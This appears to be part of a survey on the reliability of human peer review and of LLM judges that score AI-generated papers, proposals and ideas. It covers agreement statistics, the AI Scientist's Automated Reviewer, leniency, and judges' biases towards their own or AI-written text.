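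The variance among reviews of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, so careless reviewing does not seem to be the cause, at least up to 2025. The variance between papers fell much more, from 0.73 to 0.49. With more papers close to the threshold, the same amount of disagreement changed more decisions. In 2027 ICLR also reduced its scale from six levels to four, and papers had fewer reviews. These two changes account for most of that year's drop in the quality of the simulated selection.

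### Mistakes and differences in values

Low agreement does not mean that half the reviewers are wrong. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own view of this paper

The variance in review scores was 1.28 for the quality of the paper as reviewers in general see it, 0.24 for reviewers' leniency, and 1.27 for individual reviewers' views of individual papers. Leniency is the easiest to correct, because organisers can estimate how generous a reviewer usually is and adjust the scores. After this adjustment, about half of the remaining variation comes from individual reviewers' views of individual papers.

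Cortes and Lawrence call that half subjective, but it must also include plain mistakes, such as overlooking a faulty proof. The model can't separate the two, but reviewers could score the same papers again after forgetting their first scores. Any changes would be error, leaving settled opinion, which can still rest on a misunderstanding.

After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the other committee's reviews to the chairs who had handled papers with split decisions. They received responses for 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right. Some splits were clearly due to error, because one committee had missed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had found. In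 other cases, both committees knew the same facts but disagreed about how much the contribution was worth, which further checking would not settle.

Reviewers of the same paper also notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first one's points. If both sets of points are valid, the reviewers can reach different scores without either being mistaken.

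Averaging experts' scores reduces random error but can hide differences in what the experts value. If one expert gives a proposal 5 for originality and another gives it 1 for practicality, the average of 3 wrongly makes it look mediocre. Reporting separate scores for the two criteria would show why the experts differed. Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove all subjectivity. Some errors are inevitable, and varied errors may do less harm than consistent ones that always exclude the same kind of paper.

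Seven years after the 2014 conference, they also compared scores with citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, practically zero. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but the *FARS* reviewers also seemed surer about weak papers. Their confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they gave a 0 and 3.46 when they gave a 6.

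### Surgeons grade fourteen short reviews

In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, DeTemple, Störzer and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI writing tools and four surgeons in training the same prompt, which asked for a short review, with references, of laparoscopic and robotic liver surgery. Three experienced liver surgeons graded the anonymised texts on eight criteria, using a scale based on German school grades, from 1 (very good) to 5 (very poor).

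The human texts did better than the AI texts, with a mean grade of 1.87 against 2.64 (lower is better). The two groups tied on grammar, at 2.0 each. The widest gaps were on the two criteria for references, which account for about 44% of the total difference. PubMed, the main index of medical research, listed all the references in the human texts but only 46% of those in the AI texts.

The graders agreed well by the standards of peer review, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 and kappas of 0.54 to 0.72 between pairs. The mix of texts probably made agreement easier, because two of the AI tools gave no references at all, and graders can easily agree that such a text is worse than one with a proper reference list. They would find it harder to agree about 14 competent reviews.

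The study appeared in July 2026, but DeTemple and colleagues generated its AI texts before Google released its first chatbot, Bard, in 2023, using tools built on models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The grades are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The human texts were also a modest standard for comparison, since none of the writers was a native English speaker and only two had done any scientific writing before, for their doctoral theses.

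### When graders can tell

The surgeons recognised 73% of the AI texts and 92% of the human ones. This undermines blinding, because a grader who distrusts AI can mark down a text that looks AI-written, and one who is impressed by AI can mark it up.

Texts that the surgeons took for human had a better average grade (1.96) than AI texts they recognised (2.80). The surgeons may have graded more harshly when they suspected AI, or better texts may have seemed more human. The texts taken for human also include the human-written ones, which were better on average. For the AI texts alone, the published averages imply a grade of roughly 2.2 from surgeons who were fooled and 2.8 from those who were not. This difference doesn't establish whether suspicion affected the grades, because only eight grades came from fooled surgeons and three of those were for a single text, by ChatGPT-4. A fairer comparison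 would check, for each of the five AI texts that fooled just one surgeon, whether that surgeon gave a better grade than the other two did.

It is hard to keep graders from recognizing AI text when the clues are also faults, such as invented references. In the study by Liu and colleagues, reviewers suspected AI when a research plan had round-number timelines, irrelevant methods or no citations. Several of these are weaknesses that the rubric was meant to detect, so removing them would have changed the quality of the plans. Other clues, such as a "too clean" look, are not tied to quality in this way.

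Liu and colleagues had four of the paper's co-authors judge whether a human or AI had written each of 32 plans for eight physics projects. Scientists wrote eight of the plans, and AI models from mid-2025 wrote the other 24. The reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, with individual accuracy between 59% and 88%. The paper's abstract gives their accuracy as 100%, but that was the AI reviewers' accuracy. The human reviewers often interpreted the same feature in opposite ways, and one guessed "AI" for a plan after having "already selected two humans".

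The reviewers usually recognised whether a plan came from a human or an AI, but they gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. There was no obvious penalty for AI, though a penalty could have cancelled out a real advantage. Results also varied widely between projects. The human plan beat the AI plans in five of the eight, while one very weak human plan (2.4) pulled the human average down. The reviewers guessed each plan's origin before scoring it, which may have made them more aware of it as they graded. It is better to ask for the guess after scoring and to report the scores by both guessed and true origin.

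How well graders can tell AI-written text from human writing depends heavily on the texts and the graders. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of tests of this ability, describes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-generated academic passages and 64% of human ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Seventy proposals by student teams

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 one-page research proposals from 35 student teams, some of which worked with AI. Each team submitted a first version and a revision a week later. Reviewers rated overall quality and five other qualities, such as novelty and feasibility. The average across all six ratings was 3.605 out of 5, both for teams that worked with AI and for teams that didn't. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because teams of both kinds worked on the same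 research question in only one of 20 cases.

Language models tried to guess which teams had used AI, based on the methods described in the proposals, and the best models were right 67% of the time. The proposals therefore show signs of collaboration with AI, but these are too weak to identify individual proposals reliably. The study did not ask its human reviewers to make the same guess.

Chen and colleagues compared each reviewer's scores with the average of the whole panel. The typical difference was 0.57 points and the rank correlation was 0.58. For proposals on the same question, reviewers put 83% of pairs in the same order as the panel did. These figures look better than those from peer review, but they are inflated because the panel's average includes the reviewer's own score. If three reviewers gave unrelated scores, each would still have a correlation of about 0.58 with the average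 of all three, and with five reviewers the correlation would be about 0.45. Comparing each reviewer with the average of the others would avoid this problem.

The revised proposals scored 0.18 points higher than the first versions and also ranked higher, which is better evidence that the scores reflect quality to some extent.

### AI papers in real peer review

In all these studies, the graders knew they were taking part in research on writing. The AI Scientist's three papers instead went through ordinary peer review at the ICLR 2025 workshop. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the developers chose these papers because they fit the workshop's topic, had working code and were correctly formatted, but did not edit them. The reviewers knew some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

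One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the developers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI paper. The other two papers fell short of acceptance. The developers also reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference.

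Unlike a rubric score, this test compares a paper with those that human researchers were submitting at the same time. A reader cannot tell from a 4 out of 5 for clarity and argument whether a paper would be accepted anywhere. The workshop reviewers had to consider whether each paper was worth presenting, and they scored all submissions on the same scale.

The workshop was easier to get into than the main conference, though, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. At a 70% acceptance rate, three average papers would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The successful paper also reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had not worked. The test shows that the system could produce a paper of ordinary workshop standard, but not how often it does so, because there were only three papers and they were hand-picked.

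Later systems have been tested against higher standards, but with more human involvement or less reliable blinding. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper accepted as a main-conference talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. Human researchers had checked and edited it thoroughly, so the acceptance is evidence about people working with AI. For *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts scored 20 papers on detecting a diabetic eye disease, without being told which came from the AI system and which from established conferences. The scores were similar, though the AI papers scored slightly lower for coverage (3.44 against 3.68 out of 5). But the experts may have recognised some of the human papers, which were already published and came from a narrow field.

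AI-written papers score much lower when nobody selects the best ones first. The *FARS* reviewers, who knew that AI had written everything they read, gave an average rating of 3.17 on the scale where 6 means acceptance. They rated presentation higher (2.46 out of 4) than contribution (2.00), but contribution correlated more strongly with the overall rating (0.74) than presentation did (0.45). A score based mainly on the writing would therefore have left out much of what these experts cared about.

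Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its main author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that LLM reviewers scored 253 complete submissions and passed 79 on to human experts. The organisers accepted 48. Papers produced almost entirely by AI at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. This could mean that human guidance improved the papers, or that more capable researchers chose to be more involved. Because of the conference's authorship rule, readers don't have to guess whether AI was the main author, but there are no human-written papers to compare the scores with. Only one human expert reviewed each of the 79 papers.

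## How automated graders work and how closely they match experts

Experts often disagree with one another, so even an excellent LLM judge won't match them closely. A judge can also match experts about as well as they match each other while grading different qualities of the text from the ones the experts are grading.

### From text to score

An automated grader first converts the paper into input for its model. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer extracts only the raw text from the PDF, so the figures are lost. Adding a model that can interpret figures did not improve its decisions, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. To handle long papers, the review system in *Beyond Imitation* gives its main model at most ten pages of the paper, plus a smaller model's summary of the appendix. An older system tested in the same study cuts off whatever doesn't fit, so it cannot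 catch errors in the omitted text.

An automated grader's prompt sets out its role, the criteria and the possible scores. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) told three models to act as reviewers for ICLR 2026 and gave them questions based on the conference's guidelines. The models could choose from six ratings between 0 (strong reject) and 10 (strong accept), with 4 just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. They had to return the review in a fixed format so that software could collect the ratings.

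Some judges also receive reference material. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two judges the same set of related papers before asking how much a research idea would contribute. The Automated Reviewer gets no such papers and relies on what its model learned in training, so it may mistake an old idea for a new one.

Many prompts ask for an assessment before the score. A language model generates each piece of text based on the pieces before it, so the weaknesses it lists can influence the score. But Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) warn in *iRULER* that such explanations can be plausible justifications that don't reflect how the model reached its score.

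In their writing tool, also called iRULER, an LLM picks a level for each criterion. To get a total, the tool multiplies each level by the criterion's weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of levels. With weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, the total is 280/5, or 56. The tool presents this as a score from 0 to 100, but the lowest level is 1, so a text rated lowest on every criterion still gets 20, or 33 on a three-level rubric. Bai and colleagues compared the tool's scores with those of two human experts and report that they align well.

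LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same paper and prompt can produce different scores. Evaluators therefore run the judge several times and average the scores or take a vote. The Automated Reviewer generates five reviews with the same model and prompt, then merges them in a further call that serves as the area chair, who weighs a conference's reviews and recommends a decision. An average is easier to reproduce, but merging can give more weight to a serious error that appears in only one review.

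Averaging repeated runs of the same judge cannot remove an error that recurs in every run. Suppose real differences in paper quality contribute 1.0 to the variance of a judge's scores, consistent misjudgements of particular papers contribute another 1.0, and run-to-run noise contributes 0.5. The correlation between one run and real quality is then 0.63. Averaging five runs raises it to 0.69, and more runs cannot raise it above 0.71. Using several different models helps more, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

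### Scoring one text or comparing two

In absolute scoring, the judge gives each text its own score. In pairwise comparison, it gets two texts and picks the better one. Pairwise comparison suits texts of similar quality, because the judge doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means and can't give both texts the same score.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, compared four ways of generating research ideas. An automated pipeline ran small experiments on 40 ideas and wrote a report on each. GPT-5.5 then compared the anonymised reports two at a time, in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second report would cancel out. Comparing every pair in both orders would have taken 1,560 judgements. The researchers needed only 224 because they used six rounds of a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs opponents with similar records.

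The drawback of comparing papers in pairs is that a bad paper can win if the other is worse. A win rate also depends on the opposition. In a separate tournament of undeveloped ideas, Claude's ideas won 48.9% of their matches. When Artiles and colleagues repeated the tournament with only the better half of each method's ideas, Claude's win rate fell to 27.8%, even though its weaker ideas had been removed.

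Absolute scores can be compared with a pass mark, but their level depends on the judge. In the InsightPro study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rated the importance of the same ideas from 1 to 5. The system that did best with both judges averaged 4.18 from Astra and 3.26 from Opus.

### Prompted judges and models trained to review

These judges are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. Other systems use models trained on existing reviews, and *Beyond Imitation* describes two. In ReviewAgents, models learn the roles of reviewer and area chair from human reviews rewritten as step-by-step reasoning. In Reviewer2, one trained model writes prompts about particular aspects of the paper, and another uses them to write the review.

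A reviewer model trained on examples can learn how a conference uses its scale, which is hard to explain in a prompt. But it also learns the preferences and mistakes in those examples, and it needs new training data if the criteria change, whereas a prompted judge needs only a new prompt. Training on human work can also make a model unreliable on AI texts. Bevilacqua and colleagues tested essay scorers trained only on human essays, and some rated GPT's essays above human ones while others rated them below.

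Prompted judges are sensitive to how the task is worded. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez cite a study in which official conference guidelines brought automated reviews closer to human ones, while rigid rubrics could reduce the match.

### The Automated Reviewer and conference decisions

The AI Scientist's developers tested their Automated Reviewer on ICLR papers, whose acceptance decisions are public. The first set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and the underlying model, o4-mini, may have been trained on their decisions. The second set came from 2025, after the model's training data ended. For a human comparison, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and measuring how well the other committee matched them.

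| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy of rejecting everything | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| F1 for acceptance | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| F1 of accepting everything | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

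The F1 scores for accepting everything, and the 0.73 for rejecting everything, follow from the published counts and acceptance rates.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Random guessing scores 0.50. By this measure, the Automated Reviewer does about as well as the human committee, so its decisions help predict which papers conferences accept. The drop from 0.69 to 0.66 after the training cutoff is small enough to be due to chance, which suggests that the model wasn't mainly recalling decisions it had seen in training.

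Its plain accuracy on the older papers is no better than it would be if it rejected every paper unread. The same is true of the human committee, because both conferences reject most submissions and plain accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other.

The Automated Reviewer's F1 is higher than the human committee's partly because its test sets contained a larger share of accepted papers, which raises F1. The share was 27% in the NeurIPS data used for the human committee, and 35% and 44% in the two ICLR sets used for the Automated Reviewer. With the same error rates, the human committee would have scored about 0.53 and 0.57 on the ICLR sets instead of 0.49. The rest of the gap arises because the Automated Reviewer accepts papers more readily.

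The main difference between the Automated Reviewer and the human committee is that the Automated Reviewer accepts papers more readily. It accepted 45% of the older rejected papers and 52% of the newer ones, compared with 17% for the committee. Its false positive rate is about three times the human one, although *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* calls the two comparable. But the Automated Reviewer turned down far fewer of the accepted papers than the committee did.

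False positives matter most when most of the papers are weak, as AI-written papers have tended to be. Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers, and ten are good enough for a conference. At the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about eight of those ten and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good enough. A human committee would accept about five of the ten and 15 of the others, so 24% of its accepted papers would be good enough. Acceptance by either is therefore weak evidence that an AI-written paper is good, especially acceptance by the Automated Reviewer.

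Adding one instruction to the prompt can change the balance between false positives and false negatives. In tests with one review per paper, telling the model to accept when uncertain raised the false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.88. Telling it to reject when uncertain lowered that rate to 0.18, about the human level, but raised the false negative rate from 0.15 to 0.41. The developers saw no meaningful improvement and kept the original prompt. Balanced accuracy was almost the same (0.73 against 0.72), but the stricter prompt would be better for screening AI papers.

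With the default prompt, the Automated Reviewer rejected all three papers that the developers had sent to the ICLR workshop. After they adapted the prompt to workshop standards, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured. Picking one paper at random would have had a one in three chance of matching the human reviewers' choice.

### Newer models on accepted and rejected papers

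Of the 300 ICLR 2026 papers that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used, 100 had been rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 chosen for talks, the highest category. The researchers matched the three groups by topic and removed the decisions from the PDFs. The table gives median ratings, with the human ratings first averaged for each paper:

| | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
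| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated talks significantly higher than posters. Gemini was much more lenient, with a median rating for rejected papers above the acceptance threshold.

The comparison favours the human reviewers because their ratings helped determine the decisions. Their ratings were also averaged, while each model reviewed a paper only once and could give only even numbers. Which papers are chosen for talks rather than posters is also partly luck, since the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 hardly agreed on which papers deserved special presentations.

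### Agreement with experts on ideas and reports

Other studies compare judges with experts who scored the same AI-written texts. Liu, Yang and colleagues studied InsightPro, a database of research findings that helps AI agents propose new ideas. To check their judges, they had three experts and five models score 72 ideas on six qualities, including importance and novelty. GPT-6 Astra, which had generated all the ideas, agreed most closely with the experts. A general preference for its own work would not explain this agreement, because it would raise its scores for all 72 ideas. Claude Opus 5.5, the second judge in the main study, was not among the five models.

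In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 50 research proposals from nine AI systems. Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each person compared one of ten pairs of the automated research reports, with five people assigned to each pair.

| Study | Texts | Experts with each other | Judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
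| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 72 ideas | Correlation 0.57 | 0.43 (weakest) to 0.59 (best) |
| Liu, Tao and colleagues | 50 proposals | Correlation 0.56 | 0.51 to 0.59 (top three) |
| Artiles and colleagues | 10 pairs of reports | 58% of choices | 68% of choices |

In each study, the best automated judge agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. The judge's 68% agreement is not clearly higher than the experts' 58%, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%.

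Two of the three studies graded descriptions of work that had not yet been done, so they give little evidence that an automated judge can tell a sound experiment from a flawed one, as it must when grading a finished paper. The reports come closest to papers, but ten pairs is a very small sample. In Han and colleagues' tests on longer research reports, even the best setup agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

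Agreement can be much higher when graders apply a reporting checklist. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* (Zou, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an LLM drafted 20 systematic reviews on two liver-disease topics. Another LLM scored the drafts against PRISMA 2020, a checklist of what a systematic review should report, and a human reviewer scored ten of them against the same checklist. The ICC between the human and LLM scores ranged from 0.87 for introductions to 0.99 for discussions. Titles had no ICC because the LLM gave them all full marks.

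Checking whether a draft reports its search strategy takes less judgement than deciding whether an idea is important. Because only one person scored the drafts, the study cannot show whether two people would have agreed even more closely. The checklist also measures completeness more than accuracy. The drafts misreported sample sizes and effects, and several described findings that did not exist, yet their results sections averaged 68% of the marks on one topic and 75% on the other.

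### How noisy experts limit the correlation

If an automated judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other, that does not show that it can replace them. One reason is that a judge could agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other.

The limit is the square root of the experts' reliability, as in classical test theory. Here the judgement that all experts share takes the place of the true score, and each expert's personal deviations count as random error. If the experts' correlation with each other is 0.57, even a perfect judge, one that reproduced the shared judgement exactly, would have a correlation of only √0.57, or 0.75, with one of them. Averaging several experts raises the limit:

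| Correlation with | One expert | Average of two experts | Average of three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An additional expert | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| A perfect judge | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The IdeaScientist study compares its two experts with each other, but it compares the automated judges with the experts' average. An additional expert's agreement with that average would be about 0.63, slightly higher than the best judge's 0.59. With only 50 proposals, this difference could easily be chance, but the gap between the best judge and the 0.85 that a perfect judge would reach is too large for that. For InsightPro, the best judge's 0.59 is as good as an additional expert if it measures agreement with individual experts, but not if it measures agreement with the average of all three.

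Dividing a judge's correlation by the limit gives an estimate of how closely it follows the shared judgement. This estimate is about 0.70 for the best judge in the IdeaScientist study, while a single expert would score 0.75 and the average of three experts 0.89. The judge is nearly as good as one expert but clearly worse than three experts averaged together. Running it more often would not bring it level with them, because its recurring errors would remain.

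Agreement on forced choices also has a limit. Two experts would agree 58% of the time if each had an independent 70% chance of picking the report that most experts prefer, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A judge that always picked that report would agree with any one expert 70% of the time. GPT-5.5's 68% is close to this limit, although the small sample makes both figures uncertain. Such a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other because individual experts sometimes pick the report that most experts reject, and the judge never does.

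### Agreement for different reasons

Even a judge that reaches the limit may not be assessing what the experts assess. For example, experts might rate proposals by whether the method would work, while the judge responds only to how detailed the description is. If careful researchers wrote all the proposals, the sound ones may also be the detailed ones. If the two qualities were perfectly correlated, the judge would reach the limit without assessing whether any method would work. A correlation of only 0.75 between detail and the experts' shared judgement would be enough for the judge to correlate with the experts as well as they do with each other (0.57).

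If an AI system then wrote detailed proposals for both good and bad methods, detail would no longer predict soundness. The judge's correlation with the experts would fall to about zero, even though the experts would agree with each other as well as before. A validation study on the first set of proposals would not have revealed this problem.

Added detail can raise a judge's scores. Liu, Yang and colleagues had short ideas expanded into full research plans without changing the core idea. For one of their two workflows, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the importance score fell slightly. They conclude that soundness scores mainly reflect how detailed the description is. A fuller description can also contain a better argument, so some of the rise may be deserved.

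Written reviews also suggest that models and people judge papers for different reasons. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses raised in their reviews into 14 themes. The models more often criticised missing comparisons with existing methods, while people more often raised how much computation a method needed. In *Beyond Imitation*, the study's own system focused on whether claims were valid, while human reviewers focused more on novelty and clarity. Human reviewers of the same paper also raise mostly different points from one another, so these differences don't disqualify an automated judge. A judge that covers what people neglect can be a useful addition to a panel.

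Missed errors are more serious. The same study made 1,164 altered copies of 257 conference papers, inserting one contradiction into each copy. Its own system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. The best of three older systems, which included a 2024 version of the AI Scientist's reviewer, caught about a quarter as many. The study also used real papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors. The 2024 reviewer identified the stated error in 9% of them, and the best system did so in 16%. Human reviewers miss errors too, as one of the NeurIPS committees did with an incorrect proof, but different people are likely to miss different ones. If the same judge grades every paper, it can miss the same kinds of errors in all of them.

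### What automated grading does well

The strongest argument for LLM judges is their low cost. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez paid about $300 for 900 reviews, or 33 cents each, and the experiment took about three days on a laptop. At that price, researchers can grade far more texts than they could with experts. The main InsightPro comparison covered up to 10,450 ideas from 11 systems, five models and 38 research areas. An expert who spent 20 minutes on each idea would need almost 3,500 hours.

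Automated grading is also easy to repeat. Researchers can give every text the same instructions and reference material, and rerun the grading when they change one part of a system. Leniency affects these comparisons less than it affects whether a paper reaches a pass mark. In tests of the AI Scientist on three topics, the Automated Reviewer gave papers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet average scores of 2.9 to 3.4 out of 10, and papers by Llama 3.1 405B 1.1 to 1.3. The gap would be the same if the reviewer scored every paper one point too high. The developers read the papers themselves and also ranked Claude's first and Llama's last.

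Judges also improve when they run on better models. In the InsightPro study, agreement with the same three experts rose from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest model, to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. In *Beyond Imitation*, one of the older systems found considerably more contradictions when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced its GPT model. The Automated Reviewer's error rates are for o4-mini, a model from 2025, so a newer model would probably do better. But a new model can also be stricter or more lenient than the old one, so the judge needs to be compared with experts again after each change of model.

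## Systematic errors in automated scores

An automated judge makes random errors, which change from run to run, and systematic errors, or biases, which recur. Averaging scores across runs reduces only the random errors.

A judge's overall agreement with experts doesn't reveal its biases. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez point out that judges can differ in severity, in how they use the scale and in which criteria they respond to. To find a particular bias, researchers need a comparison designed for it, such as having the judge compare the same two texts in both orders.

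### Leniency and narrow range

Researchers measure leniency by comparing a judge's average score with that of human reviewers on the same papers. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, did this for 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, using the versions that the reviewers saw:

| Reviewer | Average score | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Difference | Correlation with human average |
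|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | – |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.9 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

On this scale, a 6 is just above the acceptance threshold, so all three models gave rejected papers a passing score on average. Llama's reported averages for the two groups are slightly inconsistent with its overall average.

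Subtracting 2.5 points from every GPT-5 score would correct its leniency without changing its ranking of the papers. A similar correction would not fix Llama's scores, because Llama gave nearly every paper an 8 and the few differences were unrelated to the human reviewers' judgments.

GPT-5's scores separate accepted from rejected papers less well than the human reviewers' scores do. The gap between the two groups is about 0.9 within-group standard deviations for GPT-5 and 1.5 for the human reviewers. GPT-5's raw gap is also smaller, but that alone wouldn't prove it is worse at telling the groups apart, because a judge could use a narrow range of scores and still rank every paper correctly. As in other comparisons with conference decisions, the human reviewers had an advantage because their scores were averaged and helped determine the outcome.

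Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, had two older models, Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5, score 246 articles from three leading information-systems journals on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores fell in a narrow range, with an average of 8.3, a standard deviation of 0.50, and none below 6.0 or above 9.6. They conclude that such scores tend to distinguish poorly between articles.

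Li, Qin and Sheng's evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Every article had passed review at a top journal, so the real differences in quality may be small, and the study had no independent scores for comparison. They also treat the scores as a compressed version of the true ones and calculate how much two articles must differ in true quality for their scores to differ by 0.1. Even with the widest spread of quality they consider (an average of 9 and a minimum of 5), the result is only 0.17 points. Compression is a serious problem only if random error doesn't shrink along with the range of scores, because the error then obscures the real differences.

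*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, because experts and LLM judges rated the same texts. The researchers asked the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that LLMs had generated from the research puzzles in those papers. 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. The scientists gave weak ideas low ratings, while the three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the web) put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on novelty, feasibility or the probability of being true.

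Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. Changing the scale, as in the SciSage tests, can also spread scores out without making them more accurate. Training on expert ratings worked better. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small model, on the scientists' preferences between pairs of hypotheses. On new pairs, it picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. The web-searching o4-mini gave that hypothesis the higher score 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, probably because it often gave both hypotheses the same score and ties counted as wrong answers.

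### Preference for AI-written ideas

Bao and colleagues also had two of the judges rate the authors' own hypotheses. Both judges rated the AI hypotheses as more novel. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. If these gaps of 1.1 and 2.3 points on a nine-point scale reflect bias, the bias is large.

The expert ratings neither support nor refute the judges' preference, because the scientists rated only AI hypotheses and did not compare them with human ideas. The scientists also knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have made them harsher. They gave lower novelty ratings to AI hypotheses that resembled their own, which fits the judges' view, but people may find their own ideas unsurprising simply because they have already had them. Bao and colleagues recommend a blind comparison by independent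 experts, which would be a better test.

Until someone runs that test, such judges are safer for comparing AI systems with one another than for comparing AI with people. A general preference for AI text would raise the scores of all the AI systems, but it could account for the entire difference between AI and human scores.

### Preference for the judge's own family

Some AI judges favour their own text or text by other models from the same developer. This bias is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a judge gives an answer by its own model with the rank a panel of outside judges gives the same answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has judges score only other models' responses, so any remaining preference must be for models from the same developer. It also records how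 predictable each judge finds the text, since judges may prefer familiar text.

In the medical study, judges still favoured their own model's answers after the researchers adjusted for answer order and how generously each judge scored. Removing the rubric did not weaken the preference, which suggests rubrics have little influence on it. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the preference by about 8%, so hiding the names is not a remedy. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, but that figure includes each judge's own model, so it can't show whether judges also favour other models in the family.

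Writing style is a likely cause of models' preference for their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, which left no prose style to recognise. When the judges didn't know who had made the selections, they no longer preferred their own and even slightly favoured others'. When the selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whoever had made them. Hiding authorship is therefore still sensible, but it doesn't hide a text's style.

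The evidence that models favor output from their own family is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, and found a preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. If each pairing were a coin toss, nine or more would show a preference about 7% of the time.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared GPT-5.4's verdicts on individual criticisms from peer reviews with those of experts. On whether a criticism was correct, GPT-5.4 matched the experts for 90.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, against 85.3% of AI criticisms in general. On whether a criticism was significant, it matched them for 52.5% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, against 59.4% in general. These figures measure accuracy, which also depends on how hard the criticisms are to judge, so they don't isolate favouritism towards GPT-5.2.

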